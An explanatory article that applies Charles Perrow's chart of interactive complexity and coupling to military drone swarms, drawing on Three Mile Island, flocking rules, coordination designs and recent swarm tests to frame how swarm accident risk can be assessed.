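# Drone swarms on Perrow's chart of interactive complexity and coupling

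## Perrow's accident chart and what a drone swarm is

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually aircraft, that change their behaviour in response to one another without a person steering each one. Armed forces want swarms because many small machines can cover a large area quickly and carry on after losses. A chart by the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, one of the best-known tools in accident theory, can help assess whether such a group can run safely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that engineers cannot make every technology safe by adding warnings and safeguards, because these complicate the system and can create new kinds of accident. He judged technologies on two properties, interactive complexity and coupling, and gave each an axis on the chart.

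### The two axes

The horizontal axis is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways. A component in a complex system can interact with others "outside the normal production sequence", according to the book, as quoted in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*. In a linear system, parts affect one another in the order people expect. Complexity has little to do with size. An assembly line may have thousands of parts, but a failure in the middle does not combine in some surprising way with a failure near the end, as Perrow pointed out in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. By contrast, a chemical plant reuses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later stage, so a fault can surface far from where it began. Other signs of complexity on Perrow's list are feedback loops, controls that act on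 each other, components that serve several functions at once, and operators who have to infer the state of the process from instruments because they cannot see it.

The vertical axis is coupling, or how directly and quickly a change in one part forces a change in another. Tight coupling means, in the book's phrase, "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Work cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Both tightly and loosely coupled systems can have spare capacity, but a tightly coupled system has only the spares its designers put in beforehand, while people in a loosely coupled one can usually find a substitute on the spot.

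Crossing the axes gives four quadrants, shown here with one of Perrow's examples in each.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam breaks, engineers can understand what has happened, but they cannot isolate the damage, so the first failure causes others. In a university, by contrast, people and departments affect one another in ways nobody planned (Perrow remarked that universities value this), but problems are easier to recover from. A colleague can take an absent teacher's class, a dean can withdraw a bad decision, and students can take many courses in a different order. An assembly line is predictable and also leaves room to recover when something goes wrong.

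The nuclear plant is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) explains what each property contributes to an accident. Complexity lets two or more failures interact unexpectedly, and tight coupling then turns the interaction into a cascade. University staff may be just as baffled by events as reactor operators, but they have time to work things out. A dam's keepers may have no time, but they can prepare for a breach because they know what one is. Operators of complex, tightly coupled systems lack both the time and the understanding. Perrow called the result a normal accident, or system accident, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. He called it "normal" because it arises from the make-up of the system, and he was clear that such accidents may be quite rare.

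A system's position on the chart can change. According to Perrow, air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes kept aircraft apart. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on system safety, calls Perrow's theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what people can do to manage such systems. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the two axes.

### Three Mile Island

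Perrow developed the theory from a single case, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow traced the stoppage to a faulty valve that had probably let water into the wrong equipment, but he added that the trigger hardly mattered.

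Workers had left two valves in the backup water supply shut after a routine test, and the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) lists both backup lines as out of service from the start of the accident. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts that a repair tag for other equipment covered the indicator light that would have shown the valves were shut. Pressure in the reactor system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, then stuck open. Cooling water poured out as steam while the control room light for the relief valve indicated that it was closed.

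The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so they went by the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank, which was high. Fearing that the tank would fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and more than half of the core melted.

Perrow counted four failures, three of which had happened before, and thought the staff could easily have handled any of them alone. In his 1981 account, the relief valve's light worked as its installers intended, but it misled the people reading it because it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. Scharre instead lists the light as another malfunction.

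Time was also a problem. In Scharre's chronology, the automatic safety systems and the operators had all reacted within 13 seconds, but the staff needed eight minutes to find the shut backup valves and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open relief valve. Perrow noted that steam generators of this make could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in rival designs. A very similar accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977 shows how much slack helps. The same kind of valve failed, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water, but the reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity. They found the valve and bypassed it before the core was damaged.

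Perrow contrasted system accidents with component failure accidents, in which failures follow one another in a sequence that designers could expect. The standard example is a dam break. Component failure accidents are far more common and, in Perrow's view, preventable. The classification does not depend on the number of deaths. Three Mile Island was a system accident, although the NRC found no detectable health effects from it. The gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by Perrow's figures, but it was not a true system accident because it came from large and avoidable mistakes.

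### What counts as a swarm

NATO had no agreed definition of a drone swarm when the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre serving the alliance, published *Defining the Swarm* (2022). The paper proposed a broad definition, covering any formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective, and deliberately left out how the coordination comes about. That makes sense for a soldier under attack, who cannot see whether the incoming drones are exchanging messages or following a script. For an accident analyst, however, how the drones coordinate matters most, because Perrow's horizontal axis is about how a system's parts interact.

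A narrower usage fits better. *The calm before the swarm*, an undated British primer, distinguishes a group, whose members each contribute separately to a total, from a swarm, whose capability is spread across largely interchangeable members that work together. It gives the example of an attack on a Russian base in Syria that was not a swarm attack, although news reports called it one. The attackers sent several small drones at the same time, but the drones did not coordinate with each other. These were massed drones, meaning many drones used at once that people pilot, script or direct separately.

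For the purpose of placing it on Perrow's chart, a drone swarm is a group of drones in which a change in one alters what others do. Large numbers alone do not make a swarm. War on the Rocks contrasts a hypothetical force of 500 drones, flying scripted formations in perfect time under one operator, with a swarm that adapts without a central controller or leader. Autonomy is not enough either, though usage varies. In Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, a group is more than a mass launch if its drones fly without continuous human steering and identify targets for themselves, as some Ukrainian drones did in an attack on Russian bombers. But a hundred drones that each recognise a target without taking account of the others interact no more than a hundred guided missiles do.

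The boundary is blurred in practice. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that a single application can now send commands to many drones at once while the drones exchange nothing with each other. Its claim that true swarms had not reached the battlefield is out of date. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe Ukrainian operations in which linked drones share data and software works out which of them is best placed to continue, given location, payload and chances of survival. In their account, a person still confirms the target and decides whether to strike. Fink and Westlake both develop such systems and have an interest in presenting them as mature. They credit the software of one company, Swarmer, with supporting more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but that figure does not show how many drones flew together or how much they coordinated.

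### Local rules and emergent behaviour

Drones can act together without a leader if each follows local rules. A local rule is an instruction that a drone follows using only what it senses nearby or hears from neighbours. The classic set comes from Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher who in 1987 simulated a flock of birds with three of them:

- keep apart: steer away from neighbours that are too close;
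- align: match the average speed and direction of neighbours;
- stay together: steer towards the average position of neighbours.

At every update each simulated bird adds up the three pulls:

change in velocity = *a* × (push away from close neighbours) + *b* × (neighbours' average velocity − own velocity) + *c* × (neighbours' average position − own position)

The designer chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. The drones collide if *a* is too small and drift apart if *c* is too small. The formula has no term for a flock, a destination or a leader, yet the simulated birds turn together as a group. This is emergent behaviour, group behaviour that arises from interactions between units and is not written into any single unit.

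A small calculation shows how a change in one drone's speed spreads to others. Suppose four drones, A to D, fly in single file 10 metres apart at 10 metres per second, with A in front, and each senses only drones within 12 metres. For simplicity, they use only the second rule, with *b* set at one half, so at every update a drone's speed moves halfway towards its neighbours' average. A fault then slows A to 4 metres per second. After one update, B has slowed to 8.5 metres per second. After two, C has slowed to about 9.6. After three, D has slowed to about 9.8, although it cannot sense A and has received no message about the fault. At ten updates a second, the slowdown reaches D in three tenths of a second.

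Anyone can trace that path through four drones flying in a line, but in a cloud of several hundred, each drone's neighbours keep changing, and the paths change with them.

Real drones can respond to what they sense or to what others transmit. The Robot Report describes swarm members that follow programmed rules and respond to local conditions and the behaviour of nearby drones, with no hierarchy. Drones that use radio can communicate peer-to-peer, passing messages directly to one another instead of through a central station. In a mesh network, the routes these messages take change as drones move or drop out.

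A drone is attritable if it is cheap enough that commanders accept losing it in use. Graceful degradation is the gradual loss of performance as units fail, instead of sudden collapse. iHLS's *Another Way Autonomous Swarms Are Learning to Think Together* describes a simple example from a test with two types of drone. If one is lost or a task becomes impossible, the software reassigns roles and the mission continues, whereas a reactor that loses its cooling has no similar way to keep running.

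### The puzzle

These features push a swarm in two directions on the chart. Decentralized interaction seems to push it towards complexity, because every drone is in a feedback loop with its neighbours and the behaviour users want isn't programmed into any single drone. Some engineering evidence supports this. Control systems that work well alone tend to become unstable when engineers combine them in large groups, according to *The calm before the swarm*, and the delays and errors of real sensors and radios make this worse.

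Spare, expendable units, on the other hand, seem to loosen the coupling. If any drone can replace any other, the swarm has substitutes, slack and more than one way to reach its goal, all of which Perrow listed under loose coupling. Perrow also came to think that the theory fits "hard-wired" systems best. The computer failures at the turn of the year 2000 had stayed isolated instead of combining, and Perrow suggested that some systems resemble a web, with overlapping links that dissolve and re-form, leaving many routes open. A mesh of drones seems similar. If so, a swarm belongs near the university on Perrow's chart, because its parts interact in unexpected ways but the coupling is loose enough for people to survive the surprises.

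There is reason to doubt it, because planners chose to include the swarm's spare drones, and Perrow counted designed-in spares as a mark of tight coupling. Spares also replace lost capacity without slowing anything down. In the file of four, a fifth drone at the back would have slowed down one update after D did.

Perrow's chart has entries for aircraft, military early warning and nuclear weapons accidents, but none for drones, so any placement of a swarm has to be argued from its features. The nearest precedent is Scharre's view that modern military weapon systems are complex and tightly coupled. His main military case is the Patriot, an air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Unlike a Patriot battery, a swarm is a group of interchangeable units that its commanders expect to lose.

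## Turning the chart's two axes into questions about a swarm

Perrow placed technologies on the chart by judgement, guided by a list of signs for each axis. An assessor can turn each sign into a question about a swarm and answer it from the design, the flight logs or a test. Perrow's encyclopedia entry gives eight signs of complexity and six of tight coupling, and the tables below merge those that overlap. "Limited substitutions" appears on both lists, but here it counts only towards coupling, so that one weakness does not raise both scores.

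### Questions about interactive complexity

| Sign | Question about the swarm | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | How close do drones with unrelated jobs fly, and can one disturb another? | Smallest distances in the flight logs |
| Shared functions | Which radio channel, positioning signal or program do many drones depend on? | Design documents |
| Unfamiliar feedback loops | If one drone swerves, does the disturbance come back to it through its neighbours, and does it grow or fade? | Disturb one drone in a test and record the rest |
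| Indirect information | What do drones and operators have to infer because they cannot observe it? | Compare messages and displays with recorded positions |
| Limited understanding | Can the designers predict what the group will do? | Predictions written down before each test |

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes outdoor flights of eight drones that illustrate possible answers. Each drone repeatedly calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If a neighbour's box overlapped its own, the drone took avoiding action.

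All eight drones sent their boxes over one radio network, first come, first served. That network is a shared function, because heavy traffic from one drone can delay the others' warnings. (A separate radio linked each drone to the ground.) *WiSwarm* (2022) compared ordinary Wi-Fi with a system that schedules messages. In its flight experiments, with only two drones flying, their movement and outside interference worsened the Wi-Fi connection, and data packets collided.

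The boxes are also indirect information. Phillips and colleagues compared two calculations for the same pair of drones with the same positions and speeds. With one millisecond to compute, the boxes were large and overlapped, which signalled a possible collision. With 50 milliseconds, they were smaller and did not overlap. The warning in the first log came from a shortage of computing time and had little to do with where the drones were going.

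Feedback loops are harder to spot. A drone that reacts late to its neighbours may overshoot and swing back, and the neighbours then react to the swing. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) uses simulations to find flocking rules that stay steady despite long delays. The resulting rules combine smooth responses, some slack and heavy damping. But a designer can only damp a loop that someone has noticed, and *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that operators may have to infer such loops and may not realise that they exist. The last row of the table therefore calls for written predictions, which matter even more because outdoor experience is scarce. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 research papers on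 swarms and found that only 8 percent included any outdoor experiment and 1 percent flew more than three aircraft.

### Why counting drones is not enough

The number of drones is a simple but incomplete measure of complexity, because the number of direct links also depends on how many others each drone responds to. A group of *n* drones contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 drones form 4,950. Under local rules, each drone responds to only a few others. If each responds to six neighbours and they respond to it in turn, there are 100 × 6 / 2 = 300 direct links, about 6 percent of the pairs. Doubling the swarm to 200 drones roughly quadruples the pairs, to 19,900, but only doubles the links, to 600.

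Even with few links, the drones are not independent, because a disturbance can pass from one to the next. If neighbourhoods never overlapped, a change in one drone could reach 6 others after one update, 30 more after the second and the remaining 63 after the third. Real neighbourhoods overlap, so the change spreads more slowly. If the drones were packed flat like the cells of a honeycomb, each with six neighbours except at the rim, a change in the middle would reach 90 others after five updates and the whole swarm after six. At ten updates a second, that would take 0.6 seconds.

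The layout of the links matters as much as their number. If 98 drones are split into 14 separate groups of seven, and every drone responds to the other six in its group, there are 294 links, almost as many as before, but no disturbance can spread from one group to another. An assessor therefore has to draw the network, including the shared functions. If all 100 drones use one radio channel, any of them can delay any other's messages, so all 4,950 pairs are connected.

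Chains show how far a disturbance can travel, but not how strong it will be. In the single file of four drones described earlier, the slowdown shrank from 6 metres per second at the front to about 0.2 at the back. Other groups react much more strongly. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten drones that each responded to only two neighbours. As the researchers strengthened the rule that makes drones match their neighbours' direction, the group changed sharply from a loose cluster to a school flying one way. The group was most sensitive to disturbance near the point of change.

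In simulations, that sensitive zone lay between 0.05 and 0.075 on the matching rule's setting, but outdoors it lay between 0.1 and 0.2. The change also became sharper when the researchers simulated 20 drones instead of ten. An assessor who relies on simulations or tests with a small group can therefore misjudge how a larger swarm will behave in the air.

### Questions about coupling

| Sign | Question about the swarm | How to answer it |
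|---|---|---|
| No delay possible | How late can a message or decision arrive before drones collide or the task fails? | Add delay in tests until something goes wrong |
| Fixed sequence | Can the swarm pause, go back or do its tasks in another order? | Mission plan and software |
| Little slack | How much distance, battery charge and radio capacity is left over? | Lowest values in the logs |
| Few substitutes | Which jobs can another drone take over, and how quickly? | Remove drones during a test |
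| Buffers only where designed in | If the planned reserve fails, can people or drones find another way? | Tests with failures nobody planned for |

Timing is the easiest of these to measure. In the flights by Phillips and colleagues, a full safety check took about half a second, mostly spent on broadcasting. In that time, two drones heading straight for each other, each flying at 10 metres per second, get 10 metres closer. Since the forecast covers four seconds, about three and a half remain for avoiding a collision. That may be plenty for a drone, but it is very little for a person who has to notice the problem and work out what to do.

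Whether a delay does harm depends on how the drones steer. In the mathematical model of *The Dynamics of Interacting Swarms* (2018), even a small communication delay disrupted flocking. But the six real drones of *SwarmNxt* (2026) flew for a combined two hours or so without a collision, despite delays and the loss of 0.2 percent of their data packets. They planned 1.2 seconds ahead and kept a safety margin of 45 centimetres. Two hours is a short record, but the result suggests that planning ahead and keeping a safety margin can help a swarm tolerate some delay.

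Managers can use up that tolerance. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) studied 70 US refineries and found a statistically significant relationship between a plant's resources and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A commander who orders closer formations or launches with half-charged batteries also tightens a swarm's coupling. The assessor should score the swarm as people fly it, which may differ from the manufacturer's description.

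### Different scores for different losses

According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide that applies Perrow's theory to AI, decentralization reduces coupling and increases complexity. This is too simple as a general rule for swarms because it treats coupling as a single quantity. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that engineers distinguish several kinds, including coupling in time, control and data.

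If one drone crashes in a swarm of 100 searching a stretch of coast, and the other 99 divide its strip equally, the search takes about 1 percent longer. The swarm is therefore loosely coupled with respect to the loss of a single drone.

The effect of losing messages depends on how long the loss lasts. Suppose each drone sends a new four-second forecast every half second. A neighbour can miss six in a row and still have a valid forecast, so scattered losses do little harm if drones do not turn suddenly. But if someone jams the channel for five seconds, every drone runs out of valid forecasts at about the same time.

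The same swarm is tightly coupled when scored on loss of time to intervene. Scharre treats the time between the start of a failure and people's corrective action as a key element of risk, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes slack as time, visibility and opportunity for people to step in. If a faulty reading starts a wrong turn in the middle of the honeycomb, the turn can reach every drone in 0.6 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to respond is about 100 updates behind. Averaging the three scores would put the swarm near the middle of the chart and hide this tight coupling, so an assessor should report each score separately.

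### Are the axes too vague?

Critics doubt that anyone can measure complexity and coupling reliably. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory's concepts are ill-defined, that it covers only a very small category of accidents and that it is of very limited use for policy. Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow gave vague definitions backed by examples and then scored whole industries at once. They note that he classed space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. They propose scoring the features of an actual design instead, and the questions above are meant to help with that.

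Some researchers have tried to measure complexity and coupling. Wolf built an index of refinery complexity from the number of processing units, pipes and connection points. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) summarizes his finding that complex and tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. Perrow welcomed this line of work as an effective way to measure the two properties, but the index applies only to refineries.

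Sammarco took a more general approach and drew a computer system's requirements as a network. Thirty-two people then operated simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They found the complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, but only five of the 15 network measures correlated with their judgements. Complexity can therefore be measured, but a plausible measure can easily be the wrong one. Using the number of links in a swarm as a complexity score would first require tests showing that more links go along with more surprises.

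### Scoring after the fact

Perrow himself raised a second objection, which he called a "possible circularity". In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he might have inferred a system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If air traffic control has few accidents, for example, an analyst may assume that it cannot be very complex or tightly coupled and then look for evidence of that.

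Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, go further and find that the theory apparently cannot be disproved. A system that has never had an accident could still have one, and whether an event counts as a normal accident can depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Suppose a false satellite signal makes two drones collide. An analyst who counts the satellites as part of the system would attribute the collision to an interaction between parts, while one who leaves them out would attribute it to a shock from the environment. Silvast and Kelman would still use the theory in design, because people keep building systems as though it were false.

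An assessor can reduce the problem by fixing the boundary and answering the questions before the flights begin. Scoring swarms that have had no accidents also helps. Perrow complained that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident without checking plants that had the same conditions and ran safely. His complaint applies equally to users of the chart.

### Organizations and software development

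Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that accident theorists start too late, with systems already in service, and neglect how armed forces buy and develop software. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists already knew that the Patriot's tracking lost precision when its computer ran for too long. They had written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long. Ding does not count this as a normal accident, since people understood the cause. Scharre presents both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as normal accidents. Ding accepts much of that account for the second but stresses that the Patriot's difficulty in telling friend from foe was well known before the first.

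Perrow defends the theory by saying it was never meant to cover everything. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009) reports that he maintained that system accidents come from a system's own characteristics, however well an organization runs it, and that the theory should stand alongside others. An accident caused by a known fault that nobody repaired counts as preventable. *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons ?*, a sympathetic rereading, concedes that the book's technological determinism leaves out too much of the social side.

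The two approaches can be combined. Ding accepts that complexity and coupling are useful concepts, and adds that poor software development can leave armed forces with complex, tightly coupled systems. Anyone using the tables should therefore also ask whether operators tried the controls while designers could still change them, and which known faults remain in the software.

### What a placement can predict

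A system's position on the chart predicts poorly how often it will have accidents. Leveson and colleagues observe that nuclear weapons sit in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant, yet none had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. They also note that mining sits low on the chart but has historically been very dangerous. Perrow had an answer to the nuclear weapons case, because he never used "normal" to mean frequent.

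A swarm's place on the chart doesn't indicate how severe an accident would be. Two swarms with identical software get the same placement even if one carries cameras and the other explosives. Severity also depends on the surroundings. Perrow cites a US government finding of 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the potential of Bhopal. None became a comparable disaster, because other necessary conditions were absent.

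A swarm's position on the chart does support a forecast about the kind of accident to expect. In a complex and tightly coupled swarm, some mishaps should involve combinations of failures that the designers didn't list in advance, and they should spread before anyone can intervene. If repeated trials produce only listed failures, the assessor has scored complexity too high. Forecasts that compare two designs are even safer. If two swarms have the same task and payload, the one with a shared radio channel and less spacing should produce more unpredicted failures, which testers can check.

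A swarm's score on the two axes will not identify in advance the particular combination of failures that causes an accident. The blog post *System safety engineering* suggests applying Leveson's method of hazard analysis to swarms of self-driving vehicles. The method starts from conditions that must always hold, such as "no drone leaves the test area", and works back to the control actions that could violate them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Similarly, an engineer can fit each drone with a cut-off that ends its flight at the edge of the area, regardless of why it flew there.

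## Finding out how the drones are coordinated

Most of the questions about complexity and coupling depend on whether and how the drones coordinate, which the word "swarm" doesn't settle. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, more than a thousand drones formed moving pictures in a light show. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, gives the show as an example of the complex behaviour that connected drones can produce. UNIDIR's *Swarm Robotics* (2020) says it may not be true swarming, because an external computer commanded each drone. The two sources define a swarm similarly, and both require the drones to coordinate with one another. They differ over what the software was doing, which spectators couldn't see.

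UNIDIR warns that without knowing the algorithms, it is hard to tell a swarm from a large group of robots that do not cooperate. Drones can coordinate without radio by watching their neighbours, as fish do, or by following a shared plan, so listening for radio traffic is not enough. An assessor has to find out where information goes and who or what makes decisions, then check the answer by removing a link or a drone.

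### Six designs

Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, describes four models of control: a central planner, hierarchy, consensus and emergent coordination. Scripted formations and leader-follower flight bring the list to six.

In a scripted formation, people make all the decisions before take-off. Each drone carries its own timed flight path and needs no information about the others, although designers may add a simple rule for avoiding collisions. Losing the radio link changes little, and losing a drone leaves a gap that no other drone fills. The weak point is the timetable. If two drones are due to cross the same point three seconds apart, a headwind that delays the first by three seconds brings both there together, and without an avoidance rule they collide. Designers can foresee that collision, so it would be a component failure accident.

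When one operator directs many drones, each drone reports to a person or a central computer and gets orders back. A hundred drones need only 100 links, and they affect one another only through the centre. But the centre needs enough radio capacity to receive messages from all of them, and if an enemy jams its signal, all the drones stop receiving orders at the same time. They then follow whatever fallback their designers chose, such as hovering, flying home or carrying on with the last order. Kallenborn points out that massed drones have no drone-to-drone messages for an enemy to disrupt, though their link to the operator is still a target. UNIDIR includes central control among its swarm designs when the controller is a robot, but doubts that the label fits when the controller is a person.

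In leader-follower flight, one aircraft sets the course and the others each hold a position relative to an aircraft ahead of them. How far a loss spreads depends on the arrangement. In a group of 20 where 19 aircraft all follow the same leader, losing the leader affects all 19, but losing a follower affects no other aircraft. If the 20 fly in a chain, losing the second aircraft cuts off the 18 behind it. Software can choose a new leader, but only if the followers agree on one. Complexity stays low as long as influence runs one way, because a disturbance among the followers cannot feed back to the leader.

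A hierarchy divides the drones into groups, each with its own leader, and a higher-level controller directs the leaders. If 100 drones fly in ten groups of ten, losing one leader leaves nine drones without direction until a new leader takes over, but the other 90 can continue. If the top controller fails, the groups can finish the tasks they have, but nothing reassigns work between them. The hierarchy loosens the coupling between groups, provided that they don't share a radio channel or cross each other's paths. It also makes information more indirect, because the top controller receives summaries from the group leaders instead of each drone's sensor data.

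Drones can also decide by agreement. In an auction, each drone broadcasts a bid for a task, such as its distance from a target, and the best bid wins. In a shared-state design, every drone keeps a copy of the same picture of the situation, and the group keeps the copies matched. The group can keep working after losing any one drone, but a split in the radio network can disrupt it. Suppose drone A is 400 metres from a target, drone B is 550 metres away, and they stop hearing each other. Each then holds the best bid it knows of, so both go. Designers can prevent this by requiring a majority to approve each assignment, but if 100 drones split into equal halves, neither half has the 51 votes it needs to assign the task.

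When drones share data, one drone's false reading can misdirect others that never saw the target. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* warns that constant exchange between aircraft can lead to over-reliance on shared information.

When drones follow purely local rules, the group does not depend on a leader, and no drone or person needs to know what the whole group is doing. Scharre notes that jamming communications has no direct effect on drones that coordinate by watching one another. An enemy might hijack some of the drones but could not take over the whole group by seizing a controller. However, the group's behavior is somewhat less predictable for commanders, and the group may need several rounds of adjustment to reach a good solution.

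The table shows where each design tends to move a system on Perrow's chart. The last column suggests a test to use when the documents are vague.

| Design | Interactive complexity | Coupling | Test and expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted formation | Low | Tight to the timetable, but few ways for trouble to spread | Hold one drone back: the rest fly on |
| One operator or computer | Low between drones, higher in the control software | Tight to the centre | Cut the central link: all drones go to their fallback |
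| Leader and followers | Low while influence runs one way | Tight to the leader | Move a follower at the back: the leader does not react |
| Hierarchy of groups | Medium | Tight within groups, looser between them | Remove a group leader: only that group falters |
| Voting or shared state | High | Loose for single losses, tight if the network splits | Split the network: two drones take one task, or none does |
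| Local rules | High | Loose for single losses, tight for spreading disturbances | Push one drone aside: its neighbours react, then theirs |

Real systems often mix these designs. Scharre describes a combination in which drones work out tactics among themselves, central software assigns tasks to groups, and people set the strategy. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation in Abu Dhabi, accepts that practical swarms may keep some central control.

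Scharre also suggests that the best swarm would use central planning while it has enough bandwidth and decentralize when it doesn't. Such a swarm would have two positions on the chart. Switching between modes could also cause problems, because drones at the edge of radio range may start making their own decisions while the others are still waiting for orders. Testers would need to try the swarm in both modes and during the switch.

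### Two early demonstrations

On 27 August 2015, researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university in California, flew 50 small fixed-wing aircraft at once. Their previous record, set five weeks earlier, was 30. According to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015), the aircraft performed "basic leader-follower cooperative behaviors" under two operators.

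*Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes how 50 aircraft were coordinated in flight. The team assigned them to two separate stacks of 25, with each aircraft in its own altitude slot, 15 metres from the next. An operator could broadcast one command to many aircraft, which then worked out their own roles. All 50 were in the air together for about 9 minutes and 45 seconds.

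Each aircraft broadcast its position ten times a second, for a fleet total of 500 messages a second, and estimated where the others were from the messages it received. It then chose the highest aircraft in its group as its leader. The aircraft did not vote, so they followed the same leader only if their estimates agreed on which was highest. An aircraft that had never received a message from the highest one would have chosen the second highest.

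Lost messages were common enough to make this a reasonable worry. Before launch, with all the aircraft on the ground, each one generally received six to ten of the ten messages that every other aircraft sent each second. Once all 50 were flying, messages passed less reliably between the two stacks than within them. Chung and colleagues left consensus and auction methods for later work. Their flights demonstrated real coordination, but they used leader-follower flight with preset altitudes, which keeps complexity fairly low.

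In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The US Department of Defense reported that the drones had made collective decisions, adapted their formation and shown "self-healing". William Roper, the head of the office that ran the test, said that every Perdix communicated with every other and that the swarm had no leader. If he meant this literally, there were 5,253 communicating pairs. If each drone had communicated with only six neighbours, there would have been 309.

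The department's announcement came with no data on how the drones reached their decisions. Roper said that they shared "one distributed brain", which suggests a shared state, but also compared them to swarms in nature, which suggests local rules. UNIDIR's account of the planning is more informative. The US Air Force asked for a flight plan for each drone, and planners then had to get used to reserving a "box" of airspace instead, because the drones chose their paths in flight. This rules out a fixed script but does not establish which of the decentralized designs Perdix used.

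### Systems tested or used in 2025 and 2026

*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a centrally planned system in use at the Ukrainian front. An operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for the whole group that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. Because the software separates the routes in advance, the drones do not need to respond to one another, which puts the system close to the linear side of the chart.

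The Ukrainian operations that Fink and Westlake describe involve more coordination, because software chooses which of the linked drones should continue. If the software runs on the drones, the design is close to agreement by shared state. If it runs on a ground computer, the design is central control with a faster planner, and losing that computer would stop the reassignment.

On the Russian side, the attacks most often called swarms are mass attacks with Shahed drones, which fly to a target and explode. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary published on a Ukrainian defence site, calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war and notes that people routinely apply it to large Shahed attacks. Many drones arriving together may overwhelm a defence, but a launch schedule can make them arrive together. Unless there is evidence that one Shahed changes what another does, they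 count as massed drones.

The word "coordinated" can imply more than the evidence supports, as in coverage of a US Army test at Grafenwoehr, Germany, on 12 November 2026. Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, reported "coordinated drone strikes". According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026), one drone dropped smoke on a target, and a launcher on an uncrewed ground vehicle then launched drones that struck the target autonomously. Soldiers flew another drone by hand in a separate strike. That account shows that drones attacked autonomously, and the order of events suggests that people had coordinated the parts of the operation, but it describes no exchange between the attacking drones.

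Another US test that month used larger aircraft, uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft that are meant to accompany crewed fighters. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew the jets in formation and carried out tactics for fighting opponents beyond visual range. The test demonstrated group flight under software control, but a formation can come from a leader, a central plan or negotiation between aircraft, and these produce different accidents.

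The Turkish-Italian K-SWARM programme has "swarm" in its name, but its first flight tests demonstrated an airborne operator directing two aircraft. *Leonardo and Baykar Share Details of K-SWARM Test* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that a crewed Italian M-346F light fighter took control of two uncrewed Turkish Kizilelma fighters in May 2026. Baykar, which makes the Kizilelma, contributed software for what it calls "Smart Fleet Autonomy", and the partners describe the flights as only the first phase of live testing.

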